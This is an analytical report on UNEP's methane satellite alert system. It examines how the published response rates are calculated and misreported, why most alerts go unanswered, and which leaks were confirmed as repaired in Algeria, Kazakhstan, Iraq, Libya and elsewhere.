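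A regulation of this kind would make it harder for an operator to ignore an alert in step 3. A law that binds only companies would not prevent most of the other failures on the list, because they happen inside the government. An official with the power to demand an answer still has to read the email, find the operator and have the time and equipment to check its answer.

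## How the response rate is counted and what it shows

The response rate, 13% at the latest count, measures how often IMEO hears back about an alert, not how often leaks get fixed. UNEP counts an alert as unanswered whether it stalled inside a ministry, was ignored by an operator, or led to a repair that nobody reported.

### What counts as a response

New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) gives IMEO's formula:

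Response rate = sources for which IMEO received a response ÷ sources for which MARS issued an alert

IMEO calculates the response rate over a rolling twelve months, so older alerts drop out. Each source counts once, however many plumes it produced. A response has to contain information about the event, but the IEA notes in its guide that it need not mean anyone reduced the emissions.

Four things can follow an alert, and press reports tend to merge them. At the compressor station from the previous section, they might look like this:

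| Stage | Example | Does it count as a response? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The focal point tells IMEO that the alert has arrived | No |
| Response | The operator reports that a relief valve stuck open | Yes |
| Planned repair | The operator schedules a new valve for the next shutdown | Only if someone tells IMEO |
| End of the leak | The operator replaces the valve and the plume disappears | Only if someone tells IMEO |

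A country can therefore have a high response rate while a leak continues for years. The IEA puts Mexico's rate close to 100%, but in October 2025 UNEP described a persistent source in the Gulf of Mexico. It said early attempts to fix the source had failed and the state oil company, Pemex, was still studying whether an upgrade was feasible.

How much information IMEO requires is less clear. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2024* (2024) defined a response as "plume-level information provided to UNEP". The 2025 edition described it as detailed information about the event and, where applicable, any action to reduce the emissions. In The Times of Central Asia's *UNEP Interview* (2026), Meghan Demeter, who manages MARS, said that responding meant acknowledging the alert, investigating the source and giving "timely, substantive feedback" on causes and repairs. If IMEO has become stricter, the published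 rates understate the improvement since 2024. But IMEO may just be describing the same requirement in more detail, and outsiders cannot check because the completed feedback forms are confidential.

The formula also leaves it unclear how repeat leaks are counted. If a government explains a plume in January but ignores another from the same pipeline in June, counting by source could still give one answer out of one.

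### How "answered" became "acted on"

When UNEP published the 12% figure in October 2025, UN News' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025) reported that companies and governments were "acting on only around 12 per cent of alerts". Channel Africa, a South African radio service, wrote that about 12% of alerts had "led to action".

UNEP had encouraged this reading. In the foreword to the 2025 report, Martin Krause, the director of its climate change division, wrote that almost 90% of the events UNEP had flagged "still go unaddressed by governments and companies". The executive summary said that the same share of alerts "lack follow-up". The chapter on MARS called them unanswered, which is the only one of the three descriptions that matches the formula.

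The share of alerted sources that were acted on depends on whether "acted on" means that someone answered or that less methane escaped. According to UNEP, the 88% without a response amounted to just over 900 sources. Dividing 900 by 0.88 gives about 1,020 alerted sources, of which about 120, or 12%, had an answer. In roughly the preceding year, UNEP documented 19 cases in which less methane escaped, or about 2% of alerted sources. Counting planned repairs as action would raise that share, and so would any repairs that IMEO never heard about.

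Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026), which republished a UN News article, still confused responding to alerts with fixing leaks. Its headline said that most leaks "go unfixed", but the evidence in the text was a 13% response rate. It also described UNEP's goal of an 80% response rate by 2030 as a plan to "investigate and fix" 80% of major leaks, and said that 10 countries already did this. UNEP had said only that 10 countries had reached an 80% response rate.

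Another mistake is to apply the percentage to the wrong total. Tanahair's *UNEP: Better data boosts methane action* (2025) said that nearly 90% of the more than 3,500 alerts since 2022 had gone unanswered. That would mean over 3,000 unanswered alerts, but UNEP counted some 900 sources, many of which had produced several plumes. Readers of the 2026 article could make the same mistake by taking 13% of the 5,000 alerts it mentions and arriving at 650 responses.

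### The counts behind 1%, 12% and 13%

| Published | Rate | Alerted | Answered | What UNEP counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1% | About 1,200 | 15 | Alerts about single plumes, over two years |
| October 2025 | 12% | About 1,020 | About 120 | Sources |
| July 2026 | 13% | No figure | No figure | Sources, over a rolling twelve months |

The first row comes from UNEP's *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth, but action to plug leaks must accelerate* (2024). Fifteen responses to 1,200 alerts is 1.25%, which UNEP rounded down. The counts in the second row are calculated from 900 unanswered sources and are slightly too low, because UNEP said "over 900".

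The last rise, from 12% to 13%, is too small to mean much. With about 1,000 sources in the calculation, one percentage point is about 10 sources, and because of rounding, a single extra answer could turn 12% into 13%. The IEA also gives 12% for the whole of 2025, so the rate seems to have levelled off soon after its big jump. The number of answers may still have grown if IMEO was alerting governments to more sources.

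UNEP does not seem to have published a new response rate since July 2026. Its announcement at COP31 in November, as EcoPortal reported it, updated the number of sources with confirmed reductions but not the response rate.

### Counting by source, by plume and by tonne

The choice of unit can change the rate a great deal. Suppose that a country has received alerts about five sources:

| Source | Emission rate (t/h) | Plumes |
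|---|---|---|
| A (pipeline) | 12 | 10 |
| B (flare) | 3 | 2 |
| C (storage tank) | 2 | 1 |
| D (well) | 2 | 1 |
| E (well) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 15 |

If the government answers for only one of them, its response rate under IMEO's formula is 20%, whichever one it chooses. The other two measures depend heavily on the choice:

| Measure | Only the pipeline answered | Only the storage tank answered |
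|---|---|---|
| Share of sources | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Share of plumes | 10 of 15 (67%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Share of emissions | 12 of 20 t/h (60%) | 2 of 20 t/h (10%) |

The share of plumes answered is 67% only if one explanation of the pipeline leak counts as a response to all 10 alerts about it. If IMEO credited the reply only to the plume it mentioned, the share would be 7% in both columns.

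The share of emissions that governments have answered for matters most for the climate, but it is the hardest to calculate. Estimated emission rates are often wrong by more than half, and weighting by rate alone would count a source that emitted for four hours the same as one that leaked at the same rate all year. UNEP's *Eye on Methane* platform documents a measure called persistency-weighted flux, which, judging by its name, should adjust for how often a source emits. The platform also offers downloadable data on sources and on each country's response rate, so outsiders could try to calculate a weighted rate. Until someone does, the global response rate of 12% could mean that governments have answered for most of the detected methane or for hardly any of it.

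### How much of the twelvefold rise is real

Krause called the increase from 1% to 12% "twelve-fold", but the 1% was rounded down from 1.25%. Measured from the unrounded figure, the increase was nearer tenfold.

The 2024 figure also counted plumes, while the 2025 figure counted sources. This change distorts the comparison if IMEO credited each 2024 reply to a single plume, as in the second version of the pipeline example, or if the sources whose alerts were answered had unusually many or few plumes. It would not distort the comparison if, for example, every source had four plumes and one reply answered all four alerts, because 12% of sources would then also be 12% of plumes.

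By March 2026, IMEO's alerts had covered about 3.7 plumes per source. At that ratio, the 1,200 alerts in the 2024 figure would have concerned roughly 320 sources. AAP's *Lag in response to tackle methane emissions, UN says* reported that the responses came from Algeria, Azerbaijan, Nigeria and the United States, so they covered at least four sources. They can't have covered more than 15.

| If the 15 responses covered | 2024 rate by source | Rise to 12% |
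|---|---|---|
| 4 sources | 1.25% | 9.6 times |
| 15 sources | 4.7% | 2.6 times |

The ratio of plumes to sources may have been different in 2024. If there were only two plumes per source, there would have been 600 sources, and 15 answers would give a response rate of 2.5%. The rate would then have risen just under fivefold. The true increase could be anything from less than threefold to nearly tenfold.

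The number of answers is a better guide than the rate, and it grew at least eightfold. Governments and companies had answered alerts about at most 15 sources by November 2024 and about 120 by October 2025. The rate may have grown less because IMEO was also sending alerts about perhaps three times as many sources.

The choice of period affects the rate less than the choice of unit. The 2024 figure included every alert since the pilot phase, whereas a rolling window leaves out the early alerts, most of which went unanswered. If the 1,020 sources in the October 2025 figure all belonged to the preceding twelve months, adding back the 320 earlier sources and their 4 to 15 answers would lower the rate from 12% to about 10%.

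Even that may overstate the effect, since UNEP gave no dates for the 900 unanswered sources and the October 2025 figure may have been a running total. By then UNEP had sent alerts about 4,058 plumes. At 3.7 plumes per source, that would be about 1,090 sources, close to the 1,020 implied by the response rate. Later figures also suggest that the period makes little difference. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues count just over 1,500 sources that UNEP had sent alerts about since 2023, and explanations for more than 170 of them. If those explanations are all the responses IMEO had received, the response rate for the system's whole history is about 11%.

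A twelve-month window can also make governments look slower than they are, because they have had little time to answer the newest alerts. The IEA's timetable allows up to 90 days. If alerts arrive evenly through the year, about a quarter of them are less than three months old. Leaving out all of those while keeping every answer would raise the rate from 12% to 16%. The delay can explain no more than that, so most unanswered alerts are already more than 90 days old.

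### Which countries set the global figure

The global rate combines countries that answer almost every alert with others that answer none. The IEA names Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen among those with rates close to 100%, and UNEP said the same of Oman in October 2025. For Turkmenistan, Progres.Online's *Limited Response to Methane Emissions Notifications in Turkmenistan* reports that UNEP sent alerts about almost 170 sources in 2025, the second-highest number in the world, and received no feedback on 79% of them. Earthworks, an American environmental group, cites UNEP for a 2% response rate in the United States.

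Kazakhstan's response rate is harder to determine. Demeter told The Times of Central Asia that MARS sent alerts about 298 oil and gas sources across Central Asia in 2025 and that the region's response rate was 22%, or about 66 answers. Subtracting Turkmenistan's 170 sources and roughly 36 answers leaves 128 sources and about 30 answers for the other countries, including Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

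| Country or group | Alerted sources in 2025 | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | No figure | Close to 100% |
| Brazil | No figure | Close to 100% |
| Mexico | No figure | Close to 100% |
| Oman | No figure | Close to 100% |
| Yemen | No figure | Close to 100% |
| Turkmenistan | Almost 170 | 21% |
| Rest of Central Asia, including Kazakhstan | About 130 | About 23% |
| United States | No figure | 2% |
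| 14 countries without a focal point | No figure | 2% |
| World | Probably more than 1,020 | 12% |

"No figure" means these accounts of the data do not give one. They also give no 2025 rate for Algeria, one of the four countries that answered alerts in 2024. For the United States, Earthworks quotes an IEA count of 1,300 large oil and gas events since 2022, about 10% of the world total, but this is a count of events MARS tracked, not of sources it sent alerts about.

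Central Asia strongly affects the global response rate. If the world total was about 1,020 sources, the region had 29% of them and supplied more than half of the answers. If the total was nearer 1,300, it still supplied about two-fifths of the answers. A country with many alerts can therefore add more answers at a mediocre response rate than a country with few alerts can by answering all of them.

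This also means the global rate could change quickly. If Turkmenistan had answered for its other 134 or so sources, the global rate would have roughly doubled, to 25%. If a country with five alerted sources had gone from answering for none to answering for all of them, it would have added half a percentage point. Demeter said in the interview that a high response rate takes more effort when a country receives many alerts than when it receives a handful.

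The countries with the best records seem to have received few alerts. By June 2026, ten countries had reached a response rate of 80%, about three in ten of those that had ever received an alert. But only about 57 answers came from outside Central Asia, based on the October 2025 total. If all 57 came from the ten best countries, and each had answered for exactly 80% of its sources, together they would have had about 71 sources, or 7% of the total. With 1,300 sources worldwide, the same calculation gives 9%. The dates do not match exactly, but the ten countries' share of alerted sources is clearly small.

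Most of the sources that get no response are in countries without a focal point. The IEA says that countries with a focal point respond to alerts about nearly a third of their sources, compared with 2% in the 14 countries that have received alerts but have no focal point. For those rates to produce the overall rate of 12%, about two-thirds of the alerted sources would have to be in the 14 countries.

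That estimate does not fit easily with the numbers for Central Asia. Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan all have focal points, and together they had 298 sources. A third of 1,020 is 340, which would leave only about 40 sources for Iraq, Libya, Nigeria and the other countries with focal points. Either the total for 2025 was well above 1,020, which is why the table is marked "probably more", or the IEA's "nearly a third" is an average across countries that gives Brazil as much weight as Turkmenistan. In the second case, countries without a focal point would have less than two-thirds of the sources. Either way, nine of the 14 countries without a focal point did not answer a single alert.

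## Why most alerts go unanswered

Some alerts never reach anyone who could deal with them. In other cases, the recipient confirms receipt but sends no information. Argus Media reported that IMEO sent 1,225 alerts in the first nine months of 2024. Recipients acknowledged 43% of them, or about 527, but only 15 led to a response. These seem to be the alerts behind UNEP's 1% figure, although UNEP described them as covering two years.

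About 510 alerts, 42% of all those that went unanswered, therefore received only an acknowledgement. Embassy staff may have sent some of the acknowledgements, so they don't prove that an oil and gas official saw the alert. Still, lost emails can explain only some of the missing responses. The rest depended on what recipients were able or willing to do.

### Nobody appointed to receive the alert

Countries with a focal point respond to alerts far more often than those without one, which is consistent with alerts failing because they go to the wrong person. The IEA reports responses for nearly a third of alerted sources in countries with a focal point, against 2% in the 14 countries without one. It recommends that any government appoint a focal point as its first step.

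The two rates also limit what appointments could achieve. Let x be the share of the world's alerted sources that are in countries with a focal point, and take "nearly a third" as 32%. The global rate of 12% is then a weighted average:

0.12 = 0.32x + 0.02(1 − x)

This gives x = 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about one third. The table applies that share to the estimate of 1,020 alerted sources.

| | Alerted sources | Answered in 2025 | Answered if every country matched the focal-point average |
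|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a focal point | 340 | 109 | 109 |
| Countries without one | 680 | 14 | 218 |
| World | 1,020 | 123 (12%) | 327 (32%) |

Even if every government appointed a focal point and became as responsive as the average, alerts about nearly 700 sources would still go unanswered, and the global response rate would be far below UNEP's 80% goal.

The 32% estimate is too high if the IEA's "nearly a third" is an average across countries, as Central Asia's lower response rate suggests it may be. If countries with focal points had half of the world's alerted sources, they would need to respond to alerts about only 22% of them to produce a global rate of 12%. If they had two-thirds, the figure would be 17%. Bringing the other countries up to the same response rate would then raise the global rate to 22% in the first case and 17% in the second.

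Selection is also a problem, because governments that care about methane are more likely to appoint a focal point and would probably have answered more alerts even without one. Appointing someone takes very little effort, and IMEO has worked with the EU and the United States to encourage nominations. A government that still has no focal point may have little interest in the alerts, or may distrust a system that Western governments helped to fund.

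A better test would compare a country's responses before and after it appointed a focal point. UNEP attributes the global increase in responses partly to closer contact between IMEO's staff and governments, and the network of focal points grew over the same period. But IMEO also began grouping plumes by source that year, so the global figures cannot isolate the effect of a new focal point.

Appointing a focal point is not enough to get alerts answered. The United States has one, but its response rate is 2%, the same as for countries without one.

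### Too few staff and instruments

The IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* says that regulators often lack staff, training in methane detection and the technology to check what companies tell them. Tenioye Majekodunmi, the head of Nigeria's National Council on Climate Change, said in June 2026 that "capacity and investment gaps remain significant" in developing economies. If these shortages were the main reason alerts go unanswered, poor countries would answer less often than rich ones.

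Yemen does not fit this explanation well. The country has been at war since 2014, and its focal point has no equipment for detecting methane. Yet UNEP says the focal point investigates every alert and has a 100% response rate. The focal point is inside the national oil company, which UNEP calls SEPOC and the IEA calls the Yemen Oil and Gas Corporation. UNEP supplies the coordinates, and the company inspects the site.

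At one persistent source, the company has replaced more than 50 leaking valves, but many others still leak. In what seems to be the same case, the IEA says the company reduced the leak with the resources it had, then began looking for money to finish the work. When repairs have failed, the company has sometimes shut down fields temporarily.

Yemen could do this without gas detectors because a response requires an explanation, and an operator can often find one in its maintenance records or by walking round the site. Workers can sometimes hear or smell a leak, or find it by brushing soap foam on a valve and watching for bubbles. The 50 valves suggest that a shortage of money or parts is more of an obstacle to finishing a repair than to answering the alert.

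But Yemen's perfect response rate may have been easier to achieve than it looks. UNEP does not say how many alerts the country received, and answering every alert is much easier with five than with 150. The focal point also works for the operator, so it doesn't need to find the right company or persuade it to reply. A ministry official with no staff and 20 private companies to contact could need far more help.

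In the United States, by contrast, regulators and companies are well equipped but respond to few alerts. The difference between the two countries suggests that a lack of instruments is a poor explanation for why alerts go unanswered. A lack of staff is harder to rule out, especially where officials have many alerts to handle.

### More alerts than officials can handle

A high response rate takes more effort in a country with many alerts, as Demeter told The Times of Central Asia. If workload were the main problem, countries with many alerts would answer a smaller share of them but could still answer a large number.

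Turkmenistan fits this pattern. It received alerts about almost 170 sources in 2025, or about one every two days. If the government kept each case open for the 60 days that the IEA suggests for a Level 2 leak, it would have about 28 open cases at any time. A country that received alerts about five sources a year would usually have one open case or none.

Turkmenistan responded to alerts about roughly 36 sources. If the previous section's estimate is right, the ten countries with the best response rates had about seven alerted sources each, so each could reach a 100% response rate with about a fifth as many responses as Turkmenistan gave.

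However, inaction can also lead to a large number of alerts. A leak that nobody repairs keeps appearing in satellite images and can lead to alerts year after year. Governments that ignore their leaks may therefore have more alerted sources than governments that fix them, even if workload has no effect on whether they reply.

Workload also cannot explain why nine of the 14 countries without a focal point answered no alerts, since an official with 28 open cases should manage to finish some. Some of those nine countries may have received only a few alerts. Their failure to answer probably has another cause, such as an embassy that did not forward the emails.

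### Leaks that end before the alert arrives

Some leaks stop in the days between the detection and the alert. An engineer who visits the site will then find nothing to repair, and an official may see no reason to reply. If this explains most of the unanswered alerts, recipients will tend to answer alerts about continuing leaks and ignore those about leaks that have already stopped.

Some recipients do reply about short leaks. In Libya, an operator explained a four-hour leak that began when strong winds blew out a flare. At Mawza in Yemen, workers released methane in July 2025 while trying to revive a low-pressure well. They shut the well two days later, and the operator still reported the cause.

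A short event may be easier to explain than a continuing leak. The operator can look up what it was doing when the satellite passed, and it does not need to fund a repair. Knowing the cause can also help the operator prevent a repeat. After receiving an alert about emissions during maintenance, one company in the Middle East made a poster showing staff how to avoid them and held information sessions.

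These cases show that alerts about short leaks can get answers, but not that they get answers as often as alerts about long leaks. If most of the events that MARS detects are short, they could account for most of both the answered and the unanswered alerts. IMEO already rates sources as sporadic, frequent or persistent, so it could compare response rates across these categories. A much lower rate for sporadic sources would support this explanation.

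### Repairs that don't pay the operator

The IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* estimates that more than 35 million tonnes of methane emissions could be avoided at no net cost, based on average 2025 energy prices. Nearly 30 million tonnes of that reduction would come from oil and gas production.

The estimate covers measures across the whole industry, such as replacing gas-powered pumps with electric ones. It doesn't show how many of the leaks that MARS finds would be profitable to repair. Whether repairing a single leak is profitable depends heavily on the leak's size and the price the operator gets for its gas. The table assumes a repair that costs $1 million and an operator that can sell all the gas it saves.

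| Leak | Value of lost gas per year at $3 per million British thermal units | Time to recover $1 million at $3 | Time to recover $1 million at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 t/h | $137,000 | 7 years | 44 years |
| 1 t/h | $1.4 million | 9 months | 4.4 years |
| 3.6 t/h | $4.9 million | Under 3 months | 15 months |

A company that wants its money back within two years would not repair the smallest leak at either price. It would repair the leak of one tonne an hour at three dollars but not at 50 cents, which could be the price where the government keeps gas cheap. It would have a good reason to repair the largest leak at either price.

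Several things can still prevent a large and apparently profitable repair:

- The operator may have no way to sell the gas. An oil field without a pipeline burns the gas that comes up with the oil, so relighting its flare earns nothing. This matters because malfunctioning flares are among the most common causes of the emissions that satellites detect in Central Asia.
- The savings may go to someone else. A contractor that runs a pipeline for a fee does not own the gas, and a site manager may have to pay for repairs from a budget that receives none of the extra sales.
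- The company may not have $1 million to spend, or may expect to earn more by spending it on a new well.
- The repair may require a shutdown, and the lost production could cost more than the leak. The IEA says some operators will need to wait for a planned shutdown or make large investments in infrastructure.

Practical difficulties can also delay a worthwhile repair. In April 2025, IMEO detected a leak from a gas pipeline at Al-Akkas in Iraq. The operator did not dig up and repair the pipe until the end of May, and blamed the delay on logistical and operational problems.

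All this helps explain why leaks continue, but an operator that cannot afford a repair could still answer the alert and say so. Mexico answers nearly all its alerts, even though its offshore source keeps emitting methane.

An operator may stay silent because a reply would show that it knew about a leak it did not intend to fix. The IEA recognises that companies may hesitate to return the feedback form, and suggests that governments promise to keep business information confidential. If fear of exposure is common, operators should reply less often about leaks that are expensive to fix. The feedback forms would reveal little about this even if IMEO published them, because they come only from operators that replied.

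### Officials who cannot make operators answer

A focal point with no power over companies can only ask them for an explanation. If this is a common obstacle, focal points inside regulators or national oil companies should get more answers than those in ministries without that power.

Yemen fits this prediction because the focal point can get information from its own company. The Argentine province of Neuquén also fits, since officials there inspected a site and ordered the operator to stop venting gas. But both also had people willing to investigate, and the IEA does not give separate response rates for focal points with and without legal authority.

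Regulators in the United States have legal powers over oil and gas companies, yet few US alerts get a response. Legal authority makes little difference if officials do not use it, or if the person who receives the alerts works in a different agency from the people who can act on them. The IEA's list of common obstacles to enforcing methane rules includes outdated systems for collecting company data and the need to coordinate with agencies that have other priorities.

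IMEO could learn more from countries where the focal point works for the national oil company. If authority matters, the company's own sites should have a higher response rate than private sites in the same country. Unlike a comparison between Yemen and the United States, this would hold the government's general attitude to methane roughly constant.

Kazakhstan is developing rules that would require operators to respond to leaks that satellites detect, and these may eventually provide another test of why alerts go unanswered. If responses increased after the rules took effect, while the number of alerts and the staff handling them stayed about the same, that would be good evidence that a lack of authority had kept the response rate low.

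### Governments that do not want to act

Unwillingness should be easiest to see where other obstacles are small. The United States has a focal point, trained regulators and companies with detection equipment, so a lack of means is unlikely to explain its 2% response rate. Colman and colleagues report that in October 2026 President Trump announced the end of federal methane rules, days after a satellite found a large plume near his rally in Texas.

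Even this evidence is indirect. The announcement came after the period the response rate covers, and American companies may have dealt with some leaks without telling IMEO. A government could also have a low response rate because it sees domestic regulation as its real methane policy and treats emails from UNEP as an extra task.

Many governments have made promises about methane without deciding how to keep them. By April 2026, 141 countries had updated their climate plans under the Paris Agreement. All the plans covered methane, but the IEA found that only around 20 included specific measures to cut methane emissions from fossil fuel operations, and only five set numerical targets for those cuts. This suggests that methane is a low priority in most countries, though some governments may have left out measures because they could not afford them.

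UNEP argues that a low response rate does not necessarily mean a government is indifferent. It told New Energy World that low rates "point to technical barriers" in some countries and show a need to give methane higher priority in others. Turkmenistan's record partly supports this view. It left about four-fifths of its alerted sources unanswered in 2025, but Progres.Online reports that eight leaks there have stopped after alerts, tying it with Kazakhstan for the most of any country.

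UNEP also has diplomatic reasons for caution, because it needs the cooperation of the governments it would criticise. Its director, Inger Andersen, was blunter in June, when she called inaction a choice. A lack of capacity can also be a choice if the missing capacity would cost little. A government may be too poor to replace a 40-year-old pipeline, but if it has not assigned even one official to read the alerts, it has probably decided that other work matters more.

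Critics emphasize political decisions. Colman and colleagues say in their headline that governments "shrug" at the leaks, and they describe the United States and the EU weakening or delaying methane rules just as detection improves. Thomas Pellerin-Carlin, a member of the European Parliament who opposes the EU delay, told them, "You can't reduce what you don't monitor." American and European regulators reply that the rules could raise energy prices or reduce supply. That is a poor reason to leave an emailed alert unanswered, even if it would be a reason to delay an expensive requirement.

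A call for action by UN Secretary-General António Guterres describes the barriers to cutting fossil fuel methane as "not technological, but regulatory, financial and political". It is difficult to work out how much each of those barriers contributes to unanswered MARS alerts.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

The evidence is clearest that a lack of methane detectors and a leak's short duration need not prevent a response. Yemen responds without detectors, and an operator in Libya explained a leak that lasted only hours. Missing focal points and the number of alerts do seem to affect response rates, but the size of either effect is uncertain because governments that neglect methane are likely to have both fewer focal points and more unrepaired leaks.

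Lack of staff, authority and interest are hard to tell apart from outside. A ministry that ignores methane will not hire anyone to handle alerts or ask for new powers over operators, so it looks the same as a ministry that wants to act but has no budget. Repair costs make the causes harder to separate, since an operator may ignore an official's message both because the repair is expensive and because it expects no penalty for silence.

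UNEP could tell some of these causes apart as it expands its support for governments. In June 2026, it announced a programme with Bloomberg Philanthropies to train officials and give extra help to important national oil companies. If staffing and skills are the main obstacles, response rates should rise more in countries that receive help than in similar countries that do not. But if UNEP starts with the keenest governments, this comparison will have the same selection problem as the one with focal points. UNEP would get a much clearer answer by choosing at random which interested governments to help first.

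## What happened at the leaks that were answered

Most answers explain a leak but don't lead to a confirmed repair. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues counted nearly 25 sources that had effectively stopped emitting by early 2026, or about one for every seven that governments and operators had explained. Most of the plumes came from short, permitted releases, so there was often nothing left to repair. In other cases the operator had made a temporary fix that might not last, or had begun work that would take months or years. IMEO does not count either case as fully mitigated.

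### How the count reached 46

| Announced | Mitigation cases | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 6 | 4 |
| October 2025 | 25 | 10 |
| May 2026 | 41 | 11 |
| August 2026 | 43 | No figure |
| November 2026 | 46 | 13 |

The first row is calculated from UNEP's October 2025 statement that IMEO had documented 19 of its 25 cases since the previous year's report, and that six of the ten countries were new. That leaves six earlier cases in four countries. The four were probably Algeria, Azerbaijan, Nigeria and the United States, which Africa Science News' *UNEP says Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* named as the early examples.

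The May figure appears in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (Baker, 2026), an article in the trade magazine The Chemical Engineer. For November, Sustainability Online reported that UNEP had announced five more sources at COP31, in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico.

These are the dates when UNEP announced the cases, which can be long after the methane stopped. The count rose by 16 between October 2025 and May 2026, but Baker mentions only six sources that stopped in 2026, so about ten must have stopped earlier and been added to the list later.

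The 46 cases are about 3% of the more than 1,500 sources in IMEO's alerts by March 2026. The share has since fallen slightly because IMEO has sent more alerts.

### The leak in Algeria

Hassi Messaoud is Algeria's largest oil field. UNEP's fact sheet on the case, *Satellite data to methane action*, includes an image of a methane plume there from January 1999. Better satellite data became available in 2013, and every high-quality image of the site from then on showed a plume. Scientists published evidence of large, persistent leaks at the field in 2021, but the methane kept escaping.

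IMEO began sending alerts about the source in June 2024. In September its staff held a training course in Algeria, where they presented the case to officials and to Sonatrach, the national oil company. The plume was still there on 7 October but was gone a week later, for the first time on record.

Accounts of the cause differ. The fact sheet says the methane came from an oil well, while Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say it came from a gas disposal facility. Irish Examiner's *‘Breakthrough’ as Turkmenistan starts fixing ‘mindboggling’ methane mega-leaks*, which reprints a Guardian report, says the leak came from a faulty flare and lasted almost 40 years. All three could describe the same site, but none says what the operator did to stop the leak.

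UNEP estimates that the source released 27,500 tonnes of methane a year. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues calculated this by averaging the emission rates from the 2024 images, which gives about 3.1 tonnes an hour, and multiplying by the hours in a year. UNEP compares this to the emissions of almost 500,000 cars, based on methane's warming effect over 20 years. Based on its effect over 100 years, the equivalent is about 167,000 cars.

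### Repairs in Kazakhstan, Iraq and Libya

In June 2023, EMIT detected a leak in Kazakhstan's Middle Caspian Basin. IMEO found nine more plumes between 19 July and 22 August 2024, averaging 2.3 tonnes an hour, and alerted the government and the company. The operator traced the methane to a faulty valve and replaced it on 7 April 2025. Several satellites then confirmed that the plume had gone.

This is probably the repair that UNEP and The Times of Central Asia describe without naming the field. Workers looked, listened and sniffed for the leak, then used soap foam to find the valve. UNEP says they found and replaced it "swiftly". If this is the same valve, the repair came almost nine months after the first plume of summer 2024, though the search itself may have been quick. A continuous leak of 2.3 tonnes an hour would have released about 14,500 tonnes over those months.

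The buried pipeline at Al-Akkas in Iraq leaked for about six weeks after IMEO detected the methane on 17 April 2025, until the operator dug up and repaired the pipe. IMEO also saw methane from late 2023 at another Iraqi pipeline, in the Mesopotamian Foredeep Basin. The methane had disappeared by September 2024, and the operator confirmed that it had isolated, dug up and repaired the pipe.

The four-hour leak in Libya, from a flare that the wind blew out, happened at Zaggut on 6 June 2025. Gas production was low, and the operator was burning gas for safety. The operator needed clearance before it could relight the flare. UNEP says one Libyan company is now redesigning a flare tip to include wind protection and automatic ignition.

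Eight days earlier, IMEO had detected a different kind of source in Libya's Faregh-Argub basin. Its analysts had run MARS-S2L on more than 300 of the country's oil and gas facilities and found previously unknown emissions. The operator traced them to tanks of drilling mud mixed with diesel. It used the mud in its operations, and the emissions ended.

Baker reports in *Canada plugs ‘major source’ of methane emissions* that repairs often take between one and eight months, and sometimes more than a year. Some are much faster. In April 2026, operators in Alberta, Canada, fixed a failed valve one week after the leak was first detected. The leak had released 175 tonnes of methane by then.

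### An offshore leak that continued after the replies

Mexico answered all 23 alerts it received in the year to August 2026, according to the Irish Examiner, but had not yet completed a fix. Its largest source is an offshore facility in the Bay of Campeche, probably the one that Pemex was studying in 2025. Satellites have recorded 122 plumes there since 2021. A plume in August 2026 released more than 33 tonnes an hour, the highest rate that MARS recorded anywhere that month, and an earlier one reached nearly 80 tonnes an hour.

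UNEP estimates that the facility releases about 165,000 tonnes of methane a year. It put the combined emissions from the five new cases at 125,000 tonnes, so this facility is unlikely to be the Mexican source that UNEP counted as stopped in November.

Another offshore source, in an area of the Gulf of Thailand that Malaysia and Thailand develop jointly, seems to be a flare that is not working properly. The operator's two owners, both OGMP 2.0 members, told IMEO that drone surveys had been done and that a long-term repair plan was under way. As of October 2025, UNEP expected the work to finish in 2026.

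Both sources show why a reply can be useful even if the leak continues: IMEO knows that the problem needs new equipment and can ask about progress. But a reply alone doesn't reduce the methane's effect on the climate.

### What a clear image can prove

IMEO confirms that a leak has stopped once the operator has reported the cause and the repair, and analysts checking new satellite images can no longer see a plume. It needs both the report and the images because a repair can fail, and a plume can disappear during a temporary shutdown.

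An image with no visible plume only rules out emissions above the satellite's detection limit. UNEP's fact sheet puts that limit at around 0.5 tonnes an hour for Algeria's bright, even desert. If the operator at Hassi Messaoud had reduced the leak from 3.1 to 0.4 tonnes an hour, or about 3,500 tonnes a year, the images could have looked the same as after a complete repair.

Analysts can also miss a leak above the limit, so they need more than one image. If the probability of seeing a leak in any one image is *p*, and the images are independent, the chance of missing it in all *n* images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

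| Chance of seeing the leak in one image | Missed once | Missed five times in a row | Missed ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.001% | Almost zero |
| 40% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |

A few images without a plume are therefore strong evidence that a large, constant leak has stopped, but much weaker evidence that an occasional one has. A "sporadic" source shows up in at most 20% of good images, so even ten good images without a plume could easily be luck. More images don't help if the remaining leak is always too small to see.

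Flares are especially hard to check. Raunak, Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Algerian Oil and Gas Methane Emission Point Sources from Satellites*, explain that instruments like those on Sentinel-2 and Landsat detect methane from a flare only when it is unlit, because flames and smoke interfere with the measurement. If an operator relit a flare and it burned poorly, the unburned methane would not show up in these images.

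Leaks can also come back, as one did at Yemen's Kamil field before the operator shut the well permanently. At one site in Iraq, structural damage keeps putting out the flare. The operator relights it after MARS alerts while working on a lasting repair.

### Whether the alerts caused the repairs

UNEP has described the effect of MARS in several ways. Its 2025 report says that MARS "facilitated or verified" the 25 reductions, but the same chapter says the 19 most recent happened "thanks to IMEO". UNEP's *Curbing greenhouse gas emissions*, a summary of its work in 2025, says that alerts "led to the repair of at least 19 leaks". "Verified" is a much weaker claim than the others, because IMEO can verify that a leak has ended even if it played no part in the repair.

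The flare at Zaggut, one of the 19, was out for about four hours, and IMEO usually takes at least a day to send an alert. The operator had almost certainly relit the flare before hearing from IMEO, so the alert may have helped explain the leak but could not have ended it.

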